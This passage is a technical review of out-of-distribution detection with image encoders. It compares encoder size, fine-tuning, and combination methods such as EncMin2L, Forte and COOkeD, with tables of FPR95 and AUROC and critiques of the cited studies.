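Evidence from other image encoders is mixed. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) compares base and large versions of three encoders, all fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. DeiT3 is a ViT with a different training recipe. The table gives the average FPR95 over NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and Textures.

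| Encoder | k-NN, base | k-NN, large | ViM, base | ViM, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 47.7% | **34.3%** | 36.1% | **25.0%** |
| DeiT3 | 37.0% | **35.9%** | **37.5%** | 39.7% |
| CLIP | 32.5% | **30.1%** | 30.0% | **28.0%** |

The larger ViT is much better with both detectors, while the larger CLIP is only slightly better. For DeiT3, a larger model barely helps with k-NN and makes ViM worse. All three have similar architectures, so the benefit of a larger encoder seems to depend on its training.

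The benefit of a larger encoder can also depend on the ID set. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of BiT, a ResNet variant. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the larger model had a Mahalanobis AUROC of 0.901, compared with 0.817 for the smaller one. With the two datasets swapped, the larger model had the lower AUROC, 0.946 compared with 0.955.

DINOv2 may gain less from size than DINOv3. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) reports that detection of generated images improves clearly with model size for DINOv3 but only mildly for DINOv2. That task differs from OOD detection, but in the driving tests by Keser and colleagues, larger DINOv2 models were no more reliable than smaller ones at detecting synthetic fog.

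Some comparisons of encoder size don't isolate its effect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), for example, tests 12 models, from ResNet-18 to DINOv2's ViT-G, that differ in training method and data as well as size.

### Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet

Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning DINOv2 made detection worse on three of four OOD sets, though they had expected an improvement. They fine-tuned the ViT-B on ImageNet-1K for 40 epochs with the usual classification loss. They list the following FPR95 with k-NN in their supplement.

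| DINOv2 | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | **3.0%** | **36.0%** | **42.8%** | 35.3% | 29.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 5.7% | 36.4% | 43.3% | **28.0%** | **28.3%** |

The figures confirm the claim, but two of the three declines in performance are less than half a percentage point. Textures improves by more than seven points, so the average FPR95 improves slightly. The average AUROC worsens by at most 0.005. Overall, fine-tuning made little difference with k-NN.

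Scores computed from the classifier's outputs support their claim better. When the score is the highest softmax probability, average FPR95 rises from 40.9% for the frozen encoder to 48.1% for the fine-tuned one, and on iNaturalist alone it rises from 9.1% to 25.0%. With the energy score, the average hardly changes (52.0% to 52.3%). The fine-tuned encoder is more accurate on ImageNet (86.0%, compared with 81.7%), so choosing between the two by accuracy would mean picking the one that is worse at detection with the softmax score.

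Zhao and colleagues attribute the problem to the large number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images becomes complicated, and they think ImageNet has too few images for a model to learn it without losing some of its general knowledge from pretraining.

### Dividing the classes among experts

To address this, they divide the problem into smaller ones by replacing the last block of DINOv2 with several copies, called experts, each for one group of similar classes. They base the groups on WordNet categories, then adjust them by clustering the average features of each class. A small linear layer, the router, uses the features that enter the last block to send each image to a single expert.

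Each expert learns to tell apart the classes in its own group. It has one extra class for images from all the other groups, which make up half of its training images. The expert therefore learns to reject images during training, although all of them belong to known classes. Adding groups stopped helping at about seven.

Zhao and colleagues also changed Mixup, a training method that blends two images and their labels:

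x̃ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j.

Their version tends to choose a λ close to 1 for classes that the network already recognises well, which leaves the main image almost unchanged, and it blends harder classes more strongly. The reasoning is that strong blends of well-separated classes can fill the space between them, where OOD images might otherwise stand out. Their version also includes a penalty that keeps the feature vectors from growing longer during training.

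| DINOv2 with k-NN | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.3% |
| Experts only | 22.6% |
| Modified Mixup only | 23.9% |
| Experts and modified Mixup | **17.0%** |

Both changes help, and together they remove about 40% of the errors. But the modified Mixup alone, without the penalty on feature length, gives 30.4%, which is worse than leaving the encoder frozen. Grouping the classes with WordNet alone gives 25.6%, and adding clustering lowers this to 22.6%.

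These results don't confirm that the number of classes was the problem. If it were, the method should help much more with 1,000 classes than with 100, but it removes about 40% of the false positives in both cases. With 1,000 classes, FPR95 falls from 28.3% for the ordinary fine-tuned encoder to 17.0%. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it falls from 13.4% to 8.1%.

The method also loses the main practical advantages of a frozen encoder, because it needs class labels and a long training run on eight graphics cards. Zhao and colleagues tested it on the four standard OOD sets, so it's unclear how much it would help with classes as similar as those in NINCO.

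### What training on a narrow domain removes

ImageNet contains many kinds of photograph, but a practical system is often trained on only one kind of image, such as tissue slides from one laboratory. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that such training can make a network unable to recognise even an X-ray as unfamiliar, a failure they call domain-sensitivity collapse.

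A simplified version of their argument uses two measurements per image. The first, x₁, differs between tissue types, while the second, x₂, measures the overall colour and is close to 0 for every slide. The network computes the feature z = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂. Because a₂ doesn't help separate the tissue types, weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes it towards zero. Once a₂ is zero, a picture with an x₂ of 50 gets the same feature as a slide with the same x₁, so no detector can tell them apart from z alone.

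To measure how much variety is left in the features, Yang, Kar and colleagues use the effective rank,

r = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i),

where p_i is the share of the total variance along direction i. If five directions have equal shares and the rest have none, r is 5. They trained a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, on eight single-domain datasets. For six of the eight, the effective rank was close to the number of classes. On six types of colon tissue it was 5.2, and on 67 kinds of food it was 65.3.

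Rocks and waste, whose images vary a lot within each class, kept a much higher effective rank. This supports the explanation, because the network can't discard variation that overlaps with the differences between classes.

The collapse is incomplete, since OOD images still had more energy outside the main directions than ID images on nearly all the data splits. The Mahalanobis distance and ViM give the remaining directions extra weight, which may be why they detected images from other domains better than k-NN in the same experiments.

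Fine-tuning can weaken detection even when the encoder is good to start with. When Yang, Kar and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on a single domain, its effective rank fell during training and its detection errors generally increased. They also say Fort and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken OOD detection, but Fort and colleagues found that it helped.

### A frozen teacher during training

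The method they propose uses a frozen DINOv2 as a teacher for the network in training. They first compute the average teacher features for each class and remove the directions in which these averages differ. The remainder mostly describes things unrelated to class, such as style, colour and the type of camera. The network in training has to predict this remainder, û, while it learns to classify:

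loss = classification loss + (1 − cos(h(z), û)),

where h is a small extra network applied to the features z. After training, they discard the teacher and h, so the finished classifier takes no longer to run.

The OOD images came either from other domains or from classes in the same domain that were left out of training. FPR95 here is the share of ID images rejected when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. This reverses the usual definition, so the figures aren't comparable with those from other studies. The table shows averages over the eight datasets with the Mahalanobis distance.

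| Network | Other domains | New classes, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50 with teacher | 13.9% | **59.1%** |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 with teacher | 21.5% | 64.2% |
| Frozen DINOv2 | **1.1%** | 81.2% |

The teacher improves ResNet-50's detection on both kinds of image. It helps DINOv2 less, probably because the teacher and student start as the same network, so the student has less to learn.

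The comparison between frozen and fine-tuned DINOv2 is more informative about fine-tuning, since both use the small ViT-S/14 and the same kind of detector. Fine-tuning makes detection worse on other domains, where the error rises from 1.1% to 22.3%, but improves it on new classes, where the error falls from 81.2% to 68.3%.

A frozen DINOv2 running next to the classifier would therefore catch images from other domains far better than teacher-guided training does, but it requires a second network. It would be poor at finding new classes within the domain. On colon tissue, a threshold strict enough to catch 95% of the new tissue types also rejected every image of the known types.

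Yang, Kar and colleagues attribute this weakness to features learned without labels, which they say carry no information that separates classes. That claim is too strong, because DINOv2 is trained without labels and separates ImageNet's classes well. They also used the smallest DINOv2 as their frozen encoder. A larger one might do better, since the small DINOv3 was much worse than the large one at detecting similar classes.

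Narrow fine-tuning causes a related problem in object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and name them. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) reports that, with four architectures and three domains, fine-tuning raised the detectors' accuracy within the new domain, but their boxes covered fewer objects outside it. According to the paper, no measurement on test images from the new domain can reveal this loss. Its remedy is to blend the pretrained weights back into the fine-tuned ones at a fraction of 0.25, without further training. The same blend might help preserve OOD detection, but the experiment measured which objects a network could find, not whether it flagged unfamiliar images.

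### Choosing a detector after fine-tuning

A network's training can also change which detector works best. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) ranked about 20 detectors on two networks. They trained VGG-13, an older convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a large pretrained ViT. The ID sets were CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

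For images that differed more from the ID set, the best detectors on VGG-13 used the geometry of the features, such as distances to neighbours or similarity to a typical member of each class. On the fine-tuned ViT, GradNorm and a detector based on reconstruction error were more consistently among the best. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that fine-tuning shifts the average features of each class and makes them less useful as reference points.

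The experiment can't confirm this, because the two networks differ in architecture and pretraining as well as fine-tuning. It also ranks the detectors separately for each network, so it doesn't show which network is better at OOD detection. But the result is a reason to compare detectors again after fine-tuning, even if the choice of detector mattered little for the original encoder.

Comparing encoders with only one detector can also exaggerate the benefit of fine-tuning. Janiak and colleagues found that some encoders pretrained on ImageNet-21K matched or beat their fine-tuned versions on NINCO when the detector was the relative Mahalanobis distance.

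## Does combining several encoders help?

Combining encoders helps most when nobody knows what kind of unfamiliar image will arrive. A combination usually does worse than the encoder that suits a particular shift, but it avoids the large failures that each encoder has on other shifts. The method of combining them also matters, because every extra encoder adds its own false alarms.

### Taking the strongest alarm

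Bhuyan's method, EncMin2L, leaves the decision to whichever encoder finds an image most unusual. It starts from the six diffusion models described earlier, two each for CLIP, DINOv2 and ResNet-50. Their log-likelihoods are on different scales, so the method first makes them comparable:

1. Convert each log-likelihood into a p-value, the share of held-out ID images with a lower log-likelihood under the same model. A p-value of 0.03 means that only 3% of these images looked less familiar.
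2. For each encoder, take the smaller of its two p-values.
3. Recalibrate this minimum by replacing it with the share of held-out ID images that have a smaller one.
4. Take the smallest recalibrated value across the three encoders.
5. Do the same for the held-out ID images and set the threshold so that 5% of them fall below it. Any new image below the threshold counts as OOD.

None of these steps needs class labels or OOD images.

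The recalibration corrects for the smaller of two p-values being low more often than either one alone. If the two were independent, the smaller would fall below 0.05 for 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of ID images. After step 3, 5% of ID images again fall below 0.05. The correction would matter a lot if one encoder had five models and another had one. Here every encoder has two, so the correction is about the same for all and probably changes few decisions.

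### The cost of three tests

Suppose three encoders each reject 5% of ID images, independently of one another. An ID image passes all three tests with probability 0.95³ = 0.857, so together they reject 14.3% of ID images. To bring this back to 5%, the threshold τ for each encoder has to satisfy

1 − (1 − τ)³ = 0.05,

which gives τ = 1 − 0.95^(1/3), or about 1.7%.

Real encoders are not independent, and their scores on ID images have rank correlations of 0.17 to 0.39. If the correlation were perfect, all three encoders would reject the same images and the threshold could stay at 5%, so the actual threshold lies between 1.7% and 5%. Bhuyan notes that this dependence violates an assumption of Tippett's test, the classical test based on the smallest p-value. But step 5 takes the threshold from the combined scores of real ID images, so the false alarm rate should still be close to 5%.

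Bhuyan also proves that the combination inherits the detection power of its best encoder. If p_k is encoder k's recalibrated p-value, then for any kind of OOD image and any threshold τ,

P(min p_k < τ) ≥ max over k of P(p_k < τ).

At the same threshold τ, the combination flags every image that any single encoder flags, because the minimum p-value is below τ whenever any of the p-values is. However, it also rejects more ID images at that threshold. To match a single encoder's false alarm rate, the combination needs a stricter threshold, and it can then detect fewer OOD images. For example, suppose an image has p-values of 0.03 from DINOv2, 0.40 from CLIP and 0.60 from ResNet-50. DINOv2 alone would flag it at a threshold of 5%, but the combination would accept it at its stricter threshold of 1.7%.

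The combination sometimes misses more out-of-distribution images than a single encoder does. When every detector accepts 95% of ID images, CLIP misses 13.9% of house numbers and the combination misses 30.9%. DINOv2 misses 16.3% of CIFAR-100 images and the combination misses 25.5%. ResNet-50 misses 9.0% of corrupted pictures and the combination misses 19.5%. Bhuyan writes at one point that the combination, EncMin2L, outperforms every individual encoder on all the benchmarks, but these results from the same paper contradict that.

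### Fewer bad failures

The table shows AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ID set. The top row shows the best single-encoder diffusion model for each OOD set, a choice that requires knowing in advance which shift to expect.

| Detector | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best diffusion model for each set | 0.977 | 0.964 | **0.981** |
| CLIP, k-NN | 0.930 | 0.911 | 0.921 |
| DINOv2, k-NN | **0.978** | **0.976** | 0.867 |
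| EncMin2L | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |

EncMin2L scores at least 0.942 on every set, while each single-encoder diffusion model scores 0.841 or lower on at least one. This is an advantage for a system that might encounter any of these shifts.

EncMin2L's advantage over k-NN is smaller. DINOv2 with k-NN beats it on house numbers and new classes, and CLIP with k-NN stays above 0.91 on all three sets with a single encoder. EncMin2L's main gain is on corrupted pictures, where it classifies 19.5% as familiar, compared with 61.2% for CLIP with k-NN and 74.6% for DINOv2 with k-NN. An obvious next experiment is to apply the same minimum rule to the three encoders' k-NN scores, which would need no diffusion models.

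Bhuyan also removed one encoder at a time:

| Encoders | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.961 |
| Without CLIP | 0.829 | 0.948 | 0.961 |
| Without DINOv2 | 0.958 | 0.830 | **0.972** |
| Without ResNet-50 | **0.963** | **0.953** | 0.834 |

Removing any one encoder lowers the AUROC on one OOD set by 0.11 to 0.13. On the other two sets, the AUROC rises slightly in five of six cases and stays the same in the sixth. The small rises are consistent with the false alarm arithmetic, since two independent tests need a threshold of only 2.5% each. If a system will never receive blurred or noisy images, it is better off without ResNet-50.

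With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, the combination does worse. Its AUROC on house numbers is 0.806, while CLIP's diffusion model alone reaches 0.903. On CIFAR-10 images, the combination reaches 0.892, compared with 0.923 for DINOv2's diffusion model and 0.930 for DINOv2 with k-NN.

Bhuyan attributes the result on house numbers to DINOv2 and ResNet-50, which give these images high likelihoods. Those high likelihoods can't override a low p-value from CLIP, because only the smallest p-value counts. But DINOv2 and ResNet-50 still give some ID images low p-values, which requires a lower threshold, and they detect few house numbers.

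Bhuyan suggests adding an encoder only if its scores have a correlation below 0.5 with those of the encoders already chosen. Low correlation is not enough on its own, because random scores would also pass this test and would add false alarms without detecting anything. Bhuyan pairs the rule with the two diagnostics described earlier, but the evidence for those is weak.

Adding a different kind of detector may help more than adding another encoder. Bhuyan cites a method that hides parts of an image, fills them in with a diffusion model trained on pixels, and measures the error. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, its AUROC is 0.985 on house numbers, far above EncMin2L's 0.806, but only 0.568 on CIFAR-10. It complements DINOv2, so the two might work well together.

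### Other ways to combine p-values

The smallest p-value works well when one encoder is very sure and the others notice nothing. Fisher's method suits the case where several encoders are mildly suspicious. It adds up the evidence as

F = −2 Σ ln p_k.

With three independent tests, F exceeds 12.6 for 5% of ID images. Two invented images show the difference:

| p-values | Smallest p-value (alarm below 0.017) | Fisher's F (alarm above 12.6) |
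|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.01, alarm | 12.0, no alarm |
| 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.08, no alarm | 15.2, alarm |

Bhuyan chose the smallest p-value across encoders because each encoder seemed to specialise in one type of shift. Much of this disappeared when k-NN replaced the diffusion models, so Fisher's method might do better with k-NN scores. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) prefers Fisher's method for combining OOD scores, partly because it is sensitive to the smallest p-value. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) lists Fisher's and Bonferroni's methods among the well-known options.

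Bonferroni's method divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. As *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) explains in work on language models, this keeps the overall rate within the limit however the tests depend on one another. With three tests and an overall limit of 5%, each test is allowed a rate of 1.67%. Assuming independence would raise this only to 1.70%.

The p-values are estimates from a limited number of held-out images. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) accounts for this by using conformal p-values and proves a bound on the false alarm rate. A conformal p-value is usually (1 + b)/(1 + n), where n is the number of held-out images and b is how many of them look at least as unfamiliar as the new one. With 50 held-out images, the p-value can't be lower than 1/51, or about 2%, so a combination with a threshold of 1.7% would never raise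 an alarm. Combining encoders therefore requires more held-out data than using one.

### Joining features instead of scores

A simpler approach is to join the encoders' features into one long vector and fit a single detector to it. With k-NN, the squared distance between two images is then the sum of their squared distances under each encoder.

Summing squared distances across encoders can dilute a strong signal from one of them. Suppose a typical ID image has a squared distance of 0.3 to its neighbours under each of three encoders, or 0.9 in total. If an OOD image has 0.6 under one encoder and 0.3 under the others, its total is 1.2. The squared distance has doubled for one encoder, but the total is only a third larger, which may be within the normal variation. If the encoders' feature vectors differ in length, the longest ones also dominate the sum unless they are scaled first.

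Bhuyan trained one diffusion model on the 3,328 joined features of CLIP, DINOv2 and ResNet-50. Its AUROC was 0.927 on SVHN, 0.895 on CIFAR-100 and 0.973 on CIFAR-10C. EncMin2L scored higher on SVHN and CIFAR-100 with less than half as many parameters (285 million against 647 million), but slightly lower on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10C. The joined model also needed a large network, since its AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell to 0.617 when Bhuyan halved the width of its layers.

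The comparison doesn't settle whether joining features is a bad idea. Bhuyan's network processes each encoder's features in a separate block, and by the paper's own account it learns a separate density for each encoder. The log-likelihood is then just a sum:

log p(z) = log p(z_CLIP) + log p(z_DINOv2) + log p(z_ResNet).

The experiment in effect compares adding the encoders' scores with taking the smallest one. The encoder whose log-likelihood varies most has the most influence on the sum. ResNet-50 supplies 2,048 of the 3,328 features and reacts most strongly to blur and noise, which may be why the joined model did so well on corrupted pictures.

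A joint model of the encoders' features could also detect unusual combinations. If an image's CLIP features look like those of a dog and its DINOv2 features look like those of a truck, each set is ordinary by itself, but the pair may never occur among in-distribution images. Neither the sum nor the minimum of separate scores for each encoder can detect such a mismatch.

Combining a strong encoder with a weaker one can also make detection worse than using the strong one alone. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* includes DINOSigLIP, whose name suggests that it combines DINO-type and SigLIP features, in its one-image test on industrial defects. DINOSigLIP's AUROC was 0.925, compared with 0.878 for SigLIP and 0.952 for DINOv2.

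### Forte and its neighbourhood statistics

*FORTE* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) combines CLIP, DINOv2 and ViT-MSN, a Vision Transformer trained without labels to match different masked views of an image. It computes four statistics rather than one score per encoder. Researchers originally developed these statistics to judge how well generated images match real ones.

The statistics use neighbourhoods in feature space. A reference ID image's neighbourhood extends to its k-th nearest reference image, and a new image's neighbourhood extends to its k-th nearest fellow test image. With m reference images, the statistics for a new image are:

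- **Precision:** 1 if the new image lies in the neighbourhood of any reference image, otherwise 0.
- **Density:** the number of reference neighbourhoods that contain the new image, divided by km.
- **Recall:** the share of reference images that lie in the new image's neighbourhood.
- **Coverage:** 1 if at least one reference image lies in the new image's neighbourhood, otherwise 0.

Three encoders give 12 numbers per image. Ganguly and colleagues learn which values are normal by setting aside some ID images as a mock test set and computing these numbers for each one against the reference images. They then fit a Gaussian mixture, a one-class SVM or a kernel density estimate (which places a small bump of probability on every example) to the results. This requires no labels or OOD images.

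They measured the benefit of combining several encoders in a test where some ImageNet vehicle classes were ID and others, such as fire engines and tow trucks, were near-OOD. Like Yang, Kar and colleagues, they used the reversed FPR95, the share of ID images rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD images.

| Encoders | AUROC | FPR95 (reversed) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.888 | 61.0% |
| ViT-MSN | 0.826 | 77.5% |
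| DINOv2 | 0.870 | 79.3% |
| CLIP and ViT-MSN | 0.900 | 30.8% |
| DINOv2 and ViT-MSN | 0.887 | 31.7% |
| CLIP and DINOv2 | **0.914** | **26.9%** |
| All three | 0.912 | 28.9% |

Any two encoders do better than either one alone, but adding ViT-MSN to CLIP and DINOv2 makes the result slightly worse. FPR95 falls sharply, while AUROC improves by only 0.026 over CLIP alone. This may be because a single encoder gives only four numbers, two of which are always 0 or 1. Many images may then get nearly the same score, so a small change in the threshold can reject a large group at once. The test is also flawed because the paper lists minivans among both the ID and the near-OOD classes.

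The reversed definition can change FPR95 a lot. In the earlier example with eight ID and four OOD images, the usual FPR95 was 75%. Under the reversed definition, the detector has to flag all four OOD images, and doing so wrongly flags one of the eight ID images, so FPR95 is 12.5%. AUROC is the same under both definitions.

On NINCO and SSB-hard, two of the hardest OOD sets, Forte did much better than a linear classifier on DINOv2 features. With ImageNet-1K as the ID set and a Gaussian mixture as the detector, Forte reached an AUROC of 0.983 on NINCO and 0.949 on SSB-hard. The linear classifier, using its highest raw class score to detect OOD images, reached 0.884 and 0.773.

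Ganguly and colleagues also tested changed pictures of known classes. AUROC was 0.936 for drawings and other styles (ImageNet-R), 0.823 for corrupted pictures (ImageNet-C) and 0.593 for newer photographs collected to resemble ImageNet (ImageNet-V2). They count detecting these changes as a success, but a full-spectrum benchmark would count it as an error.

Forte, with a one-class SVM as the detector, separated knee MRI scans from two public datasets with an AUROC of 1.000 in all three comparisons. The datasets differ in scan settings, such as slices 3 mm thick in one and 0.7 mm in part of the other, so the test shows sensitivity to how a scan was made, not to disease. The test did not compare Forte with any single encoder. Results were much less stable with kernel density estimation as the detector. In two of the comparisons, its FPR95 averaged about 20% over ten runs with a standard deviation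 of 39 points, which is consistent with two runs failing almost completely and eight making almost no errors.

### Why Forte needs a batch of images

Recall and coverage depend on the other images in the test batch, so the same photograph can get different scores in different batches. Suppose k is 5 and a photograph of a tow truck lies at a distance of 3 from the nearest ID images. If the batch contains many similar tow trucks, the photograph's fifth-nearest test image may be only 0.5 away. No reference image lies within that distance, so coverage is 0 and the truck looks unfamiliar. If it is the only tow truck among ordinary ID images, its fifth-nearest test image is more than 3 away. Reference images probably lie within that distance too, so coverage is 1. A photograph tested alone has no test neighbours.

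The proof in the paper's appendix uses a different definition, in which the new image's neighbourhood extends to its k-th nearest reference image. This would remove the dependence on the batch, but it would also make recall and coverage useless, because the neighbourhood would always contain k reference images. Recall would be k/m and coverage would be 1 for every image, ID or OOD. The proof's claim that both are close to zero for OOD images is therefore wrong under its own definition.

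*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applied Forte to harmful text and measured how much the batch contributes. The reversed FPR95 was between 21% and 35% with only precision and density, which work for a single input, and at most 1.6% with all four statistics. The effect on images may differ, but this suggests that much of Forte's advantage comes from evaluating many test inputs together.

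Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues acknowledge that recall and coverage turn the method into a two-sample test, which compares one group of images with another. They argue this is usually not a problem, because a working system also receives a mixture of ID and OOD images. That may hold for a hospital checking a new archive of scans. The argument is less convincing for a car that must react to one frame, or for a system where unfamiliar images are rare and unlike one another.

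This also makes Forte hard to compare with single-image detectors. Its Gaussian mixture version has an AUROC of 0.976 with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. Bhuyan got the same AUROC from DINOv2 with k-NN, using one encoder and scoring each image separately.

### Combining class predictions

With class labels, one can combine models through their predictions. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, use three classifiers:

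- a network such as a ResNet, trained or fine-tuned on the ID images
- zero-shot CLIP, which compares an image with the class names
- a linear probe, meaning a single linear layer trained on frozen CLIP features

They average the three sets of class probabilities and use the entropy of the average, −Σ p_c log p_c, as the measure of unfamiliarity.

Averaging the classifiers' probabilities before computing the score makes the score reflect disagreement between them. Suppose there are three classes and each of three classifiers gives 0.9 to a different one. The average of their highest probabilities is 0.9, so the image looks familiar. But averaging the probabilities for each class gives 1/3 for all three, so the entropy is as high as possible. In the experiments, averaging the separate confidence scores was consistently the worst option.

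This method also works with encoders of different sizes. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that an earlier method of combining models' features requires the same number of features from each model, and that averaging weights requires compatible architectures.

The table shows AUROC on OOD classes that resemble the ID classes. The models are a fine-tuned ResNet-18 and a CLIP ViT-B/16, and the score is the highest averaged probability.

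| ID images | OOD images | ResNet-18 | CLIP probe | Zero-shot CLIP | COOkeD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | NINCO | 0.777 | 0.769 | 0.751 | **0.822** |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.832 | 0.799 | 0.740 | **0.843** |
| Satellite images | Other land types | 0.949 | **0.963** | 0.725 | 0.943 |
| Textures | Other textures | 0.715 | **0.807** | 0.596 | 0.777 |

The combination helps most on ImageNet, where the three classifiers are about equally good. On satellite images and textures, zero-shot CLIP is much worse than the other two but has the same weight in the average, and the probe alone does better than all three together. Giving zero-shot CLIP less weight might help, though one would have to choose the weights without OOD images. Accuracy on ID images could guide that choice, since zero-shot CLIP is also the least accurate of the three on both datasets.

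With a CLIP ViT-B/16, NegLabel's negative words give an AUROC of only 0.550 on unfamiliar textures, while COOkeD with a ResNet-50 reaches 0.794. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026), which proposes another fusion method for CLIP, argues that a strong match between image and text is not enough for reliable OOD detection.

COOkeD does not always beat a good detector on a single network. On ImageNet-1K, a ResNet-50 with SCALE, which rescales the network's features before computing its score, has an average AUROC of 0.814 on NINCO and SSB-hard. COOkeD reaches 0.763 with the same ResNet-50 and a CLIP ViT-B/16, and matches SCALE only with the larger ViT-L/14, at 0.817. Another detector, CombOOD, has a higher published result of 0.952, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues left it out of their additional tests because of problems with its implementation.

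A larger encoder can also help more than additional models. On ImageNet-1K, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD sets, a probe on CLIP ViT-B/16 has an AUROC of 0.807. Adding zero-shot CLIP and a ResNet-50 raises it to 0.849, while moving the probe to ViT-L/14 instead raises it to 0.872. Using all three with the larger CLIP gives 0.885.

The extra models help more when the training labels are unreliable. On a version of CIFAR-100 with about 40% of the training labels wrong, the probe on ViT-L/14 reaches 0.795, while the three classifiers together reach 0.888. Zero-shot CLIP isn't affected by the wrong labels because it doesn't use the training labels.

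## What can high detection scores hide?

A high AUROC means a detector separated two particular sets of images. It can still be misleading about how well the detector will work in real use, either because unusual features are a poor sign of an unfamiliar image or because the test images are flawed.

### Unusual features and unfamiliar images

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues argue that feature-based detectors check whether an image's features lie far from those of the ID images, while the user wants to know whether the image comes from a different source. A detector can therefore miss OOD images and flag ID ones. Suppose the ID images show cats, aeroplanes and trucks. The detector accepts a dog whose features fall among those of the cats, but flags a hairless cat in a knitted jumper, which may lie far from every stored cat. Changing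 the threshold can't fix both errors, because a threshold loose enough to accept the hairless cat still accepts the dog, and one strict enough to reject the dog rejects more cats.

Both errors occur with real images. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. An experiment in *ImageNet-OOD* shows the opposite error. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's prediction unchanged but lowered the photograph's familiarity ranking under ViM by 38.4%.

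The experiment with dogs is weak evidence against frozen general-purpose encoders. Its ResNet-18 was trained only to separate three classes, and that training didn't require features that distinguish dogs from cats. Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, but they don't think a larger encoder or more data can solve the problem.

To test this, they compared 12 encoders, from ResNet-18 to CLIP's ViT-L/14 and DINOv2's ViT-G/14. For each one, they trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features. This "oracle" has information that a real detector lacks, so they treat its remaining errors as irreducible. With DINOv2's largest model, the oracle's AUROC was still below 0.95 when ImageNet was the ID set and ImageNet-OOD's 637 other classes were OOD.

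"Irreducible" is too strong a word for these errors, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can draw only a flat boundary. If the ID features filled a ball and the OOD features formed a shell around it, the oracle would do no better than chance, even though distance from the centre would separate them perfectly.

The ordinary detectors also did worse than the oracle, and a large gap remained as the encoders grew. Irrelevant features explain much of this gap. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in the features, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average across four networks trained on ImageNet. But they needed OOD images to choose these directions, and the best choice for one OOD set was often bad for another. With a ViT-S/16, the directions that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

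Likelihood has a similar limitation. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image with features z is OOD depends on the ratio

p(z | OOD) / p(z | ID),

and a model fitted to ID images estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example with a single feature, which has a mean of 0 for ID images and 2 for OOD images, and a variance of 1 for both. An accurate model of the ID images treats values near 0 as the most familiar, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A score that simply falls as the feature rises does better, at 0.92, although it is a terrible model of the ID images.

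When Li and colleagues deliberately made a Gaussian model of ResNet-50 features less accurate, it detected ImageNet-OOD images better. Ding and colleagues found the opposite with diffusion models on DINOv2 features, where higher ID likelihood went with better detection. Choosing a detector's settings by ID likelihood may therefore work for some encoders and fail for others.

However, the one-feature example also shows why measuring distance from the ID images is a sensible choice when we don't know what the OOD images look like. If the OOD images had a mean of −2 instead, the accurate model would still have an AUROC of 0.86, while the other score's AUROC would drop to 0.08. Li and colleagues want methods that instead directly estimate the probability that an image came from a different source, but that requires assumptions about OOD images, which they acknowledge are often unpredictable.

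### Features that include too much

Irrelevant features can hide an anomaly even when the encoder has recorded it. Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, explain this with a simple model. The ID images have d independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An anomaly differs only by a shift of Δ in one of them. The detector uses the squared distance from the mean, which averages d for ID images and d + Δ² for anomalies. Its standard deviation for ID images is √(2d), so the gap between the averages, measured in standard deviations, is

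Δ² / √(2d).

With a shift of 4, the gap is 16/√16 = 4 standard deviations for eight features, but only 16/√1024 = 0.5 standard deviations for 512 features. The extra features add random variation but no information about the anomaly.

Reiss and colleagues also tested frozen encoders on pictures of cars and faces. In each test, one value of an attribute, such as one facial expression, was ID, and all other values were anomalies. They compared a k-NN detector with a linear classifier trained on labelled ID and anomalous images. The table shows AUROC with a DINO ResNet-50.

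| Attribute | k-NN | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Car model | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Height from which the car is seen | 0.774 | 0.837 |
| Identity of a person | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Facial expression | 0.600 | 0.892 |
| Hair colour | 0.585 | 0.871 |
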